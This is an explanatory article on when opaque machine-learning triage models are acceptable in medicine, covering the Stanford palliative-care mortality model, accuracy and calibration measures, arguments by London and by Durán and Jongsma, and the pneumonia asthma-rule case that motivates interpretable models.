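# Opaque predictive models in clinical triage: when their use is acceptable

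## What triage models predict and why clinicians cannot see inside them

Clinical triage means deciding which patients get attention or a scarce service first, or at all. Doctors and nurses have long done this by judgement, with the help of short checklists and scores. Over the past decade, hospitals have added machine-learning models, which find statistical patterns in the records of past patients and use them to estimate what will happen to new ones. Some of these models are simple enough to read, but others are opaque, meaning that the people who use them cannot follow how they get from a patient's data to a prediction. A model may be opaque because it is too complex, because its owner keeps it secret, or both. Doctors, computer scientists, ethicists and regulators disagree about whether, and under what conditions, an opaque model should be allowed to direct a clinician's attention.

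The best-documented case is palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness, improve quality of life and support the patient's goals. It can start at any stage and run alongside curative treatment. Hospitals have too few palliative specialists to see everyone who might benefit, so they need a way to choose which patients to see.

### The Stanford model

*Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2017) describes a model developed at Stanford University to help with that choice. A national registry estimated that 7 to 8% of hospital admissions in the United States needed palliative care, and fewer than half of those patients received it. Specialists could not read every chart to find the rest, so they depended on referrals from treating physicians, who may fail to refer patients because they are optimistic, short of time or inclined to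 continue treatment already under way. *Compassionate intelligence*, a Stanford Medicine magazine feature on the project, cites a study in which 343 physicians estimated how long the patients they had sent to hospice would live. Only 20% of the estimates were accurate, and the physicians overestimated survival by a factor of five.

Scores for this purpose already existed. The Palliative Performance Scale rates how well a patient walks, eats and manages self-care, which takes a face-to-face assessment, and the CARING checklist uses six criteria to find people at risk of death within a year. Avati and colleagues considered the available tools too limited because some came from small samples, some used few variables, and some covered only certain groups of patients. They also found it hard to state explicit criteria for who benefits from palliative care. So they trained their model to predict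 death, which hospital records do contain, and took a high risk of death as a sign of need. The palliative-care team checked this substitution by reading 50 charts. The model predicts deaths 3 to 12 months ahead. With less than three months left, there is too little time to set up palliative care. Beyond twelve months, death is hard to predict, and a small service has more urgent patients to see.

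One patient in the study was an 81-year-old man with a history of bladder and prostate cancer and 60 recorded days in hospital. To turn such a history into model inputs, the researchers first fix a prediction date. For an inpatient this is the second day of the stay, because the first test results usually reach the record within 24 hours. They divide the 365 days before that date into four slices: the most recent 30 days, the 60 days before those, the 90 before those, and the earliest 185. The more recent slices are shorter, which gives recent events more emphasis. Within each slice, a program counts how often each code for a diagnosis, procedure, prescription or type of visit appears. The man's record held the code for past bladder cancer four times. If two of those entries fell in the most recent slice and two in an earlier one, the program would produce a separate count for each slice.

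The inputs also include age, sex, race and ethnicity, along with summary figures such as the largest number of codes a patient received in a single day. After the researchers dropped every item that occurred in 100 patients or fewer, 13,654 numbers remained to describe each person. On average, 74 of these were nonzero.

These numbers enter a deep neural network with 18 hidden layers of 512 units each. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and sends the result to all the units in the next layer. The last unit converts its inputs into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of death in the window. During training on 177,011 past patients, an optimisation procedure gradually adjusted the weights so that the output moved towards 1 for patients who had died and towards 0 for those who had survived.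 The output for the 81-year-old was 0.946, and he died within the window.

Stanford Medicine describes the daily routine with a hypothetical patient who enters hospital at 9 p.m. At midnight the program collects the patient's codes from the past year and computes a probability. In the morning Stephanie Harman, a palliative-care physician and co-leader of the pilot, gets an e-mail that lists newly admitted patients with an estimated risk of 90% or more but gives no reasons. Harman reads the records, judges whether each patient has palliative needs, and on a typical day discusses two or three of them with the doctors treating them. Her team still takes ordinary referrals, so a patient whom the model misses can still reach her.

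The first results included some obvious errors. One patient was put on the list because a doctor had ordered an MRI scan under the insurance code for a brain tumour. The doctor later entered "No brain tumor" in the record, but the model counts codes and does not use free text. Nigam Shah, the informatics researcher behind the tool, left the inputs unchanged and said the algorithm needed to learn to handle such cases.

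That version of the model is no longer in use. By 2022, Stanford's hospital-medicine service was using a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, report that it takes 13,189 inputs and still predicts death in 3 to 12 months. It now flags patients at a predicted risk of 0.25, and all clinicians at the hospital can see the flag in the record system, whereas the earlier list went to the palliative-care physician.

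Research on such tools has grown quickly. *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Vu, Steinmann and colleagues, 2023) searched one database up to February 2022 and found 22 studies. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) searched six databases up to February 2026 and found 121. The broader search accounts for some of the increase, but 84 of the 121 studies appeared in 2021 or later. Death or survival was the main prediction target in 51 of the 121 (42%). Clinical use has lagged. Eighty studies (66%) tested a model only on its developers' own data, 20 tested one on outside data, and 21 (17%) reached prospective or clinical use. About half (61 studies) reported some method of making the model or its predictions understandable, including the use of models simple enough to need no separate method.

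### What the accuracy figures mean

Avati and colleagues set aside 22,134 patients for the final test, selecting them retrospectively by the same rules as the training patients. Of these, 1,606 died within the window, about 7%. A program that predicted survival for everyone would be right 93% of the time but identify none of the patients who died, so accuracy is of little use here and other measures replace it.

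Acting on a predicted probability requires a threshold above which the model flags a patient. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Avati and colleagues chose the threshold at which precision was 0.9 and measured a sensitivity of 0.34 across all test patients and 0.32 among those in hospital. Across all test patients, the model flagged about 607, of whom some 546 died within the window and 61 did not. It missed roughly 1,060 others who died in that window. A doctor using such a list can trust most of the names on it but cannot take a patient's absence from it as reassurance.

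Raising a model's alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software, offers its customers an End-of-Life Care Index that estimates the risk of death within a year. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, include a study of the index in 215,731 adults aged 65 or older. At a threshold of 0.15, the index had a sensitivity of 57% (the share of people who died that it flagged) and a precision of 12% (the share of flagged people who died). At 0.45, sensitivity fell to 23% and precision rose to 22%. The choice between these thresholds depends on a service's staffing and the consequences of errors, because the model's properties cannot determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each patient found.

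AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The Stanford network reached 0.93 on all test patients and 0.87 on admitted ones. The relevant figure for the hospital's list is 0.87, because the list contains only inpatients. That figure is probably lower because most inpatients are already ill, and patients who will die are harder to distinguish from other sick patients than from people who came in for a routine visit.

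A model can rank patients well and still predict their risks inaccurately. Halving every predicted risk would leave the order of the patients, and so the AUROC, unchanged, but a patient with a true risk of 80% would appear to have a risk of 40%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Avati and colleagues found their model reasonably calibrated, with estimates slightly too low at the high end. They also reported a Brier score of 0.042. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. Giving every test patient the same 7% risk would have scored about 0.067.

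Another common measure of calibration is the number of observed events divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher ratio means the model predicted too few events. Lu and colleagues' audit found ratios of 1.5 for Stanford's tree model and 2.5 for Epic's index among hospital-medicine patients. The audit counted an event when a physician said the patient's death within the year would be no surprise, so these ratios compare the models' predictions with doctors' expectations rather than with actual deaths.

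A precision of 90% is also easy to confuse with a risk threshold of 90%. If a model is well calibrated, patients above a 90% risk threshold each have a 90 to 100% chance of dying, so a list of those patients has a precision above 90%. That list is shorter than one with a precision of exactly 90%, and it misses more of the patients who will die.

### Complexity, secrecy and missing information

Avati and colleagues published the design of their network in detail, including the number of layers, the kinds of input and the method of training, but neither clinicians nor engineers can follow how it reaches a score. A network of that shape contains about 11.4 million weights: 13,654 × 512 between the inputs and the first hidden layer, 17 × 512 × 512 between the hidden layers, and 512 before the output. Anyone with the file could print the weights, but a single weight has no meaning that a doctor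 could use. The effect of a bladder-cancer code on the score depends on the other codes in the record, because the network combines them through 18 hidden layers.

Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, works differently. With 46 inputs it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆x₄₆

where p is the probability of the outcome, each x is an item of patient data and each b is a fixed coefficient. A reader who has the coefficients can see how much each item moves the prediction. One more unit of x₁ adds b₁ to the left-hand side whatever else is in the record. Epic's End-of-Life Care Index is a model of exactly this kind, with 46 inputs that include age, insurance status, laboratory values, diagnoses and medications. But Epic keeps its documentation on a site that requires institutional access, so people outside its customer hospitals cannot look the model up.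 Epic could end that sort of opacity by publishing the formula. Publishing the Stanford network's weights would leave it as hard to read as before.

Secrecy also makes a developer's claims harder to check. Patel and colleagues combined Epic's own results for the index at three sites and got an AUROC of 0.89, while three independent studies gave a combined 0.76. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Epic because two of the independent studies included only cancer patients, among whom the sick are harder to distinguish, but the large study of older adults still found an AUROC of only 0.82.

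Clinicians may also not know how developers trained and tested a model, whatever its form. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, compiled 220 items that 15 reporting guidelines ask developers to disclose. They looked for these items in the documentation that Epic supplied to users of 12 widely adopted models, as it stood in March 2021. The median document reported 39% of the items that applied to it. All 12 gave an AUROC, but none gave a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty for its performance figures, and half did not say how the developers had handled missing data. Fewer than one in ten listed the model's coefficients or its most predictive inputs. These gaps matter even to someone who doesn't want to look inside a model, because judging whether its test results will carry over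 to another hospital requires knowing which patients the developers tested it on.

*How the machine thinks*, an article about credit scoring, spam filters and similar systems, describes three forms of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics and scale of machine learning. Technical illiteracy is a problem in hospitals too, since few clinicians have studied machine learning. Teaching them would help with some models, but it would not help Harman much with the Stanford network, because the engineers also struggle to interpret its millions of weights.

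Someone can understand one of a model's predictions without understanding the model, which would require knowing how it would respond to any record. They only need to know which entries in the patient's record raised or lowered that patient's score. Avati and colleagues draw this distinction. They concede that interpreting a very deep network may be infeasible, and instead provide a method that lists the most influential codes for a single patient.

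In the case of the mistaken brain tumour, such a list could have shown Harman that a tumour code had raised the patient's score, and she would have seen from the chart that the code was wrong. But doctors order scans under the code for a disease they want to rule out, and Shah could not have learned from the list how many other patients the model scored too high as a result. He would have had to study the model's behaviour across many records. Stanford Medicine reports a similarly widespread flaw in another Stanford project, a program for recognising cancerous moles in photographs. Many of the photographs of cancers included a ruler, and the program had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. The researchers discovered this when they analysed the results as a whole, and they ran later tests on photographs without rulers.

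### Three uses of the same score

How much this matters depends on how a hospital uses the score. A score of 0.946 might prompt a doctor to offer the 81-year-old a conversation about his wishes. It might place him above other patients on a specialist's list. A hospital or an insurer might also cite it as a reason to refuse him an intensive-care bed or other treatment.

Stanford adopted the model "to add more to a patient's care without taking anything away", as Harman told Stanford Medicine. A false alarm then takes her time to read a chart and might lead to a conversation that the patient did not need yet. Vu and colleagues argue that referring a patient to palliative care too early will do hardly any harm, because the patient can continue to receive treatment for the disease. They want a stricter standard for models that predict whether a therapy will work, since a wrong prediction there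 could deprive a patient of a treatment that would have helped. Their argument is plausible, but it assumes that other doctors will treat a referred patient just as they would have without the referral.

Once the service is full, patients who are offered it have to queue. If Harman's team can take on only two or three people each day, each false alarm may use up a place that another patient needed, and a patient whom the model ranks too low waits longer even though no one has refused her the service. This problem is more pressing when the threshold is low. In the audit by Lu and colleagues, Stanford's tree model flagged 38% of hospital-medicine patients and 75% of cancer inpatients. A small team with that many flagged patients still has to decide whom to see first, by score or by some other rule.

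When a model is used to withhold care, a false alarm harms the patient it wrongly marks as dying. The mistake can also go unnoticed, because if doctors stop treating him and he dies, his death looks like a correct prediction. Stanford Medicine warns that companies or hospitals could use black-box algorithms to deny care to certain classes of people. Harman's routine offers some protection against a bad score, because a physician reads the chart before anything happens and the worst usual outcome is an unnecessary visit. Patients would have neither safeguard if they were refused care on the score alone.

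### Four views

Some people think tested accuracy is enough to justify using a model, even if no one can explain how it arrives at its predictions. Others would allow only interpretable models for decisions this serious, because people can inspect and correct them. Some object that clinicians owe patients reasons, which an opaque score may be unable to supply. Still others accept an opaque model, but only where a wrong flag does little harm and a clinician makes the decision.

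## The case for relying on tested accuracy alone

Doctors have always used some treatments that nobody could explain, and have judged them by whether patients improved. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued for judging machine-learning models the same way. He held that a hospital may use a model nobody understands if careful testing has shown that it is accurate at its task. He also held that a general rule against opaque models would harm patients. Much of the later debate responds to his argument.

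### London's argument

London argues that the expectation that experts should be able to justify their advice suits structural engineering but not medicine, because doctors understand the body far less completely than engineers understand bridges. Engineers know how materials behave under load and understand nearly all the other causes at work in a bridge. They can therefore explain to a town council why one design is safe and another is not, and the council can hold them to account.

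Many accepted treatments would fail a standard that required knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for half a century without a settled explanation. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) criticises London but collects further examples from other authors, including penicillin, acetaminophen (paracetamol) and electroconvulsive therapy. Someone who accepts these treatments cannot consistently reject a model just because nobody knows how it works. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument because it requires models to meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

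London argues that doctors need not insist on explanations even where they can get them, because medical explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. A mistaken theory of how drugs act also led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. Researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it, but stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements got cancer more often, and died more often, than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though theories of disease guide their design.

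London concludes that testing is patients' main protection. A trial can show that a treatment works even though the theory behind it is wrong, or that it does harm despite a persuasive theory. Researchers can similarly test a model by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients, without understanding its hidden layers. They can also run the model on thousands of old records, measure its errors and improve it, which is much harder to do with a doctor's judgement.

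Finally, the argument holds that demanding explanations can harm patients. If an opaque model detects a disease more accurately than a readable one, a hospital that insists on the readable one will miss some patients and send others for unnecessary tests. Unless some other benefit offsets these risks, London wrote, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". He leaves room for a simpler model where someone can show such a benefit.

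London gives no estimate of how much accuracy is at stake. *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* (Beil, Proft and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of deaths after cardiac arrest in which machine learning reached an AUROC of 0.87 and conventional scores 0.80. Given 100 pairs of patients, each with one who died and one who survived, the machine learning model would rank about seven more pairs correctly. But a readable model built from the same data might also have done better than the conventional scores. Some computer scientists deny that readable models have to be less accurate. If they are right, London can no longer claim that preferring readable models leads to more deaths. He could still say that opaque models are permissible, but hospitals would have less reason to choose them.

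London also thinks a readable model can mislead, because people mistake the associations it displays for causes. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher risk of hospital readmission. A doctor who could see this link would still not know what the negative test indicated or how to prevent the readmission. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) warns that when a separate method produces the explanations, clinicians may trust a model because its explanation fits what they already believe, or dismiss a good model because its explanation does not. The article proposes basing trust on validation and on studies of how a model affects the decisions doctors and patients make together.

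McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021), in *Believing in black boxes*, also point out that concerns about unexplained models apply equally to many well-validated treatments and to clinical judgement. They conclude that explanations have instrumental value, meaning they are worth having when they improve something else, such as performance or trust. On this view, the list of influential codes that could have alerted Harman at Stanford to the mistaken brain-tumour code would be valuable because it would have prevented an error. But McCoy and colleagues deny that a model must be explainable before medicine can have good evidence for using it.

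### Trust in a reliable process

London shows that medicine often manages without explanations, but he says less about why a doctor would be justified in believing a particular output. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer that question with a theory they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the older philosophical idea that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her, even if she doesn't know how her visual system works. Durán and Jongsma argue that if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are likewise justified in trusting the dose it gives.

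They express this as a comparison of two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | earlier results were right by luck)

Suppose two programs have each given the correct dose to 20 patients, one because it is well built and the other by chance. Their records look the same, but only the first record is a reason to trust the dose for patient 21. The difficulty is to tell the two programs apart without being able to follow either of them. Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence for this from earlier work on computer simulations by Durán and Nico Formanek:

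- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares a program's results with known solutions, and validation compares them with data from the world. The Stanford team's test of its model on past patients was a validation.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model. They might, for example, change a detail of a patient's record that should not matter and see whether the score jumps. Beil and colleagues warn that neural networks can make unexpected errors after changes that look irrelevant to a person.
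- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** A method that has worked in many earlier systems deserves more trust than an untried one.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the system and its results make sense, as the Stanford palliative-care team did when it read 50 charts.

Durán and Jongsma focus most on expert knowledge because so much of medicine depends on it. They do not say how much evidence of each kind is enough, so two hospitals could accept their theory and still disagree about the same model.

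Supporters of relying on tested accuracy also argue that explanations cannot replace it. To explain an opaque model, engineers usually write a second program that reports which inputs mattered. A doctor must then judge whether the second program describes the first correctly, and she can rarely follow the second program either. She would need either a third program to explain the second or evidence that the second is reliable. If evidence of reliability is acceptable for the second program, it should be acceptable for the original model too. This argument is effective against post-hoc explanations but has little force against logistic regression, because the coefficients a doctor reads are the model itself.

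Durán and Jongsma are not fully consistent about transparency. They present computational reliabilism as a theory that does not require it, but later propose transparency as an additional sign of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient. In *Response to our reviewers*, they report that several commentators had questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. The position is easier to defend if transparency is one useful kind of evidence among several, because requiring it would rule out the models the theory was meant to permit.

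Even a reliable prediction does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. In palliative care, a doctor might accept that a patient will probably die within the year and still think it is the wrong week to raise the subject. For this reason, Durán and Jongsma want doctors and patients to deliberate about an algorithm's recommendations rather than follow them blindly.

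### How well doctors predict death

The case for opaque models also depends on what they are compared with. London points out that doctors constantly make judgements that other people cannot inspect. A doctor who treats a patient older or sicker than those in a drug's trials has to estimate how the drug will work, and it may be unclear what she based her estimate on or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London adds that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to predict and undervalue statistical methods.

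*Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000) found that only 20% of doctors' survival estimates for hospice patients were accurate, a figure Stanford Medicine cited in support of its model. Christakis and Lamont followed patients who entered five hospice programmes in Chicago during 130 days in 1996. When each patient was admitted, they telephoned the referring doctor and asked how long the patient would live. The doctors gave these estimates to the researchers and not to the patients, so they had no need to soften them. The analysis covered 468 patients and 343 doctors.

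Half of the patients died within 24 days. Christakis and Lamont counted an estimate as accurate if the patient's actual survival was between 0.67 and 1.33 times the prediction, so for a patient who lived 24 days, any estimate from about 18 to 36 days was accurate. By this measure, 63% of estimates were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. When they accepted any estimate within a factor of two, 34% were accurate.

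On average, doctors predicted that patients would live 5.3 times as long as they did. This figure is an average of ratios, so patients who die very quickly raise it a great deal. A patient who was expected to live 30 days and died after three contributes a ratio of 10. The average ratio was about 8 among patients who died within 30 days, but about 1.4 among those who lived for 91 to 180 days. The most experienced quarter of doctors made fewer errors, while doctors who had known a patient longer made more. Christakis and Lamont suggest getting a second opinion from a doctor with less personal investment in the patient. A statistical model could serve a similar purpose, since its output does not depend on how long anyone has known the patient.

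Later evidence is more mixed. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covers 42 studies published up to June 2015, including the one from Chicago. When clinicians chose from a list of survival periods, their accuracy ranged from 23% to 78% across studies. Even with only two options, accuracy was 78% in one study and 32% in another, which is worse than chance. When clinicians named a length of time, the typical error ranged from 86 days too short to 93 days too long. The studies differed too much for White and colleagues to calculate an overall figure, and no profession or specialty was consistently more accurate.

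Clinicians seem to do better when they estimate probabilities. White and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.78 for the four studies that asked for the chance that a patient would survive to a given date. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists a similar question about 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer. For each patient, the specialists estimated how long the worst-off 10% of similar patients, half of them, and the best-off 10% would live. These estimates were well calibrated, and 10% of the patients died sooner than the time given for the worst-off 10%, as expected. Some of the error in the Chicago study may therefore come from asking doctors for a single length of time, which is a harder task than the one the Stanford model performs.

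The comparison supports London's claim that unaided judgement is a weak standard, but it does not show that a model would do better. The Stanford network's AUROC of 0.87 came from hospital inpatients, many of whom were likely to recover, whereas the clinicians in White's review were judging people already receiving palliative care, who are harder to rank. The Chicago patients are also a poor match for the Stanford task, because 381 of the 468 died within 90 days, before the model's prediction window opens. Their doctors had already referred them to hospice, so the study cannot show how often doctors overlook patients they should have referred. A fair test would compare doctors' and the model's probability estimates for the same outcome in the same patients.

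Doctors and models are also opaque in different ways. Beil and colleagues agree that human thinking is hard to inspect, but people can ask a doctor to justify a conclusion they doubt. London replies that such justifications are often rationalisations, which may not reveal the doctor's actual reasons. That is probably true, but a rationalisation can still be useful. If a doctor says that a patient is dying of a brain tumour, a colleague can check the record and find that the patient doesn't have one, whether or not the tumour was the doctor's real reason.

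### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who do not, so it can show that the drug helps even if nobody knows how it works. A validation study measures whether a model's predictions come true. Like a study of whether a blood test detects a disease, it does not show whether patients end up better off.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients and 90 of them die within the year. If their doctors had already arranged palliative care for all of them, the model has achieved nothing. If the palliative-care team has room for only ten, it can't see most of the flagged patients. If doctors had overlooked these patients and the team can see them all, the model may do a lot of good. The precision measured in the validation study would be 90% in all three cases. Hatherley and colleagues make a more general version of this objection to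 London, arguing that the benefit of a prediction depends on how clinicians and patients respond to it, and that a less accurate model that clinicians understand might lead to better results.

Aspirin is also the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on how local doctors order tests and enter codes, as the Stanford patient with the mistaken tumour code showed. As a result, [a model that passed its tests at one site can perform worse at the next]. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge this problem, citing Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and whose reliability differed between New York and Copenhagen. On their own theory, then, a doctor in Copenhagen could not justify trusting the system by pointing to its results in New York.

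Defenders have a reasonable answer to the problem that a model's accuracy can vary between sites. Drugs don't work equally well in everyone either, and regulators deal with this by approving them for particular uses. London proposes something similar for models. Developers would state which tasks they had tested a model for, try it on several datasets that reflect different settings, and find the conditions under which its accuracy breaks down. Hospitals would keep checking it after adopting it. These measures would take time and money, but none of them requires anyone to understand how the model reaches its predictions.

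The objection that validation does not measure benefit is harder to answer. A defender could say that it is unfair to demand a trial for a model when doctors' own prognoses guide referrals without one. But a hospital that buys a model is changing its practice, and it needs some reason to expect the change to help. Because the model usually advises doctors rather than replacing them, the useful comparison is between doctors with the model and doctors without it, which a study of the model's accuracy alone does not provide.

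Before a hospital deploys a model, London wants prospective trials that compare it with standard care on clinically meaningful outcomes. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, predicts that the most convincing basis for trust will be real-world evaluations that show better outcomes or decisions than current practice. The strongest version of this view therefore requires much more than a high AUROC on old records, though not an explanation.

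Most palliative-care models fall far short of that demand. Most of the studies that Zaidi and colleagues reviewed tested a model only on its developers' own data. Few reached prospective or clinical use, and even those may not have compared the model with standard care. A hospital following London's advice would still have to test most of these models on its own patients, and then run a trial or find one from a similar hospital, before using them routinely.

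## The case for using only interpretable models

A model can pass a test on old records and still be dangerous, because the test records may contain the same misleading pattern as the records it learned from. In the 1990s, a set of pneumonia models learned such a pattern, treating a history of asthma as a sign that a patient was less likely to die. The researchers noticed because some of the models were interpretable, so a person could see how each input changed the prediction. The case has become a leading argument for using only interpretable models when a mistake could be fatal.

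### The asthma rule

A team at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to reduce the cost of care by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods for the task, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules. The data covered 14,199 adult inpatients with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died. Each record held 46 items, such as age, temperature, blood-test results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

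The rule program produced statements such as "if systolic blood pressure is 60 or below, predict death". *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and his colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' own account, since they give no figures for intensive-care admissions and the 1997 paper does not mention the rule.

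The rule described the records correctly but would have been a bad guide to triage. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they go to intensive care, and that 20% would die if they stayed at home. The hospital records contain only the first situation, so a model can learn only the first of these two probabilities:

P(death | asthma, usual hospital care) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, treated at home) = 0.20

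A doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know each patient's risk without treatment. If she sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%, she takes away the treatment that made these patients' risk low.

Cooper and colleagues knew of this weakness in their data. They explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but this assumption fails for patients with asthma. They could not test it because their database included no outpatients, and an experiment that assigned very sick people to stay at home would have been unethical.

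Testing the model on the 4,352 patients held back would not have revealed the problem. Those patients came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients also got intensive care, so the low-risk predictions for them would mostly have come true. The mistake would have done harm only once doctors acted on the scores. A prospective trial of the kind London recommends might have caught it. But some asthma patients in the trial might have died first, and with few of them enrolled, the researchers might not have noticed a pattern.

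The Pittsburgh team found the error by reading the asthma rule, which was written in words. The logistic regression had a negative weight on asthma, which the team could change to zero or a positive number. The neural network had only about 600 weights, compared with 11.4 million in Stanford's network, but Cooper and colleagues still found it difficult to see what the smaller network had learned or to add medical knowledge to it.

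The researchers assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, since it was trained on the same data. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they decided against using the network on patients because they could not tell what else might need correcting. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression for the planned trial, even though its AUROC on one dataset was 0.77 and the network's was 0.86.

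People can investigate an opaque model to some extent. For example, someone who suspects that the model mishandles asthma can enter the same patient with and without asthma and compare the scores. This kind of test finds only problems that someone has thought of, whereas a readable model displays all its terms, including those nobody suspected. In a lecture, Caruana (2017) described a hypothetical model built from a million patients' records, with an AUROC of 0.95 on test data, and said it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

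### How an additive model works

Logistic regression is readable but rigid, since one more year of age changes the risk score by the same amount at 30 as at 80. Statisticians in the 1980s developed a more flexible form, the generalized additive model, which replaces each straight line with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the probability of death, b₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that converts one input into points. Caruana and colleagues also allow a few terms that depend on two inputs, written fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). Their pneumonia model has 46 inputs and uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. A reader can view each single-input term as a graph and each two-input term as a coloured map. One pair is age and cancer, because the youngest patients have the highest risk among those with cancer, whereas risk rises with age among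 those without it.

A program fits the curves by adding together many small decision trees, each of which uses only one input. It then selects the pairs of inputs that would most reduce the remaining errors. The program repeats the fitting on 100 random resamples of the data, and the spread of the results determines each curve's error bars.

Suppose a 45-year-old with asthma has pneumonia and a temperature of 41.6°C. The baseline in the pneumonia model is about −2.20, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being under 50 contributes −0.27 and so high a fever about +1.00. Caruana and colleagues do not state the asthma value as a number, so take it to be −0.30, and let all the other terms be zero. Then:

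−2.20 − 0.27 + 1.00 − 0.30 = −1.77

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.77) ≈ 14.6%

If the hospital admits patients with a risk of 15% or more, it sends this patient home. A doctor who looks at the four numbers can see that asthma is lowering the score, which contradicts what she knows about the disease. If she sets that term to zero, the total becomes −1.47 and the risk 18.7%. If she decides that asthma should add 0.30, the risk is 23.7%. Either way the hospital admits the patient, and predictions for people without asthma don't change.

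The doctor still has to choose between zero and +0.30, and she can't settle this from the records because they contain no asthma patients who stayed at home. Her correction would make the model safer but would probably lower its AUROC slightly on the test data, where asthma was associated with survival.

Caruana and colleagues compared their model with four others on the pneumonia data and on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For the second they had 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients and 3,956 inputs. The AUROCs were:

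| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and matched the best opaque model on readmission. Logistic regression did noticeably worse on readmission, so a hospital that required a readable model and considered only the oldest kind would have lost some accuracy. The pneumonia differences are less certain, since only about 470 of the test patients died and the table has no confidence intervals. The table also doesn't include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science,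 reports that the additive model is as accurate as the best networks the team had trained on the pneumonia data in the 1990s. Those networks are old, but a modern one might not do much better on 46 inputs.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew on examples like this to argue against opaque models in general. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining an opaque model after the fact is a poor substitute for having a readable one, and that developers can usually find a readable one of similar accuracy.

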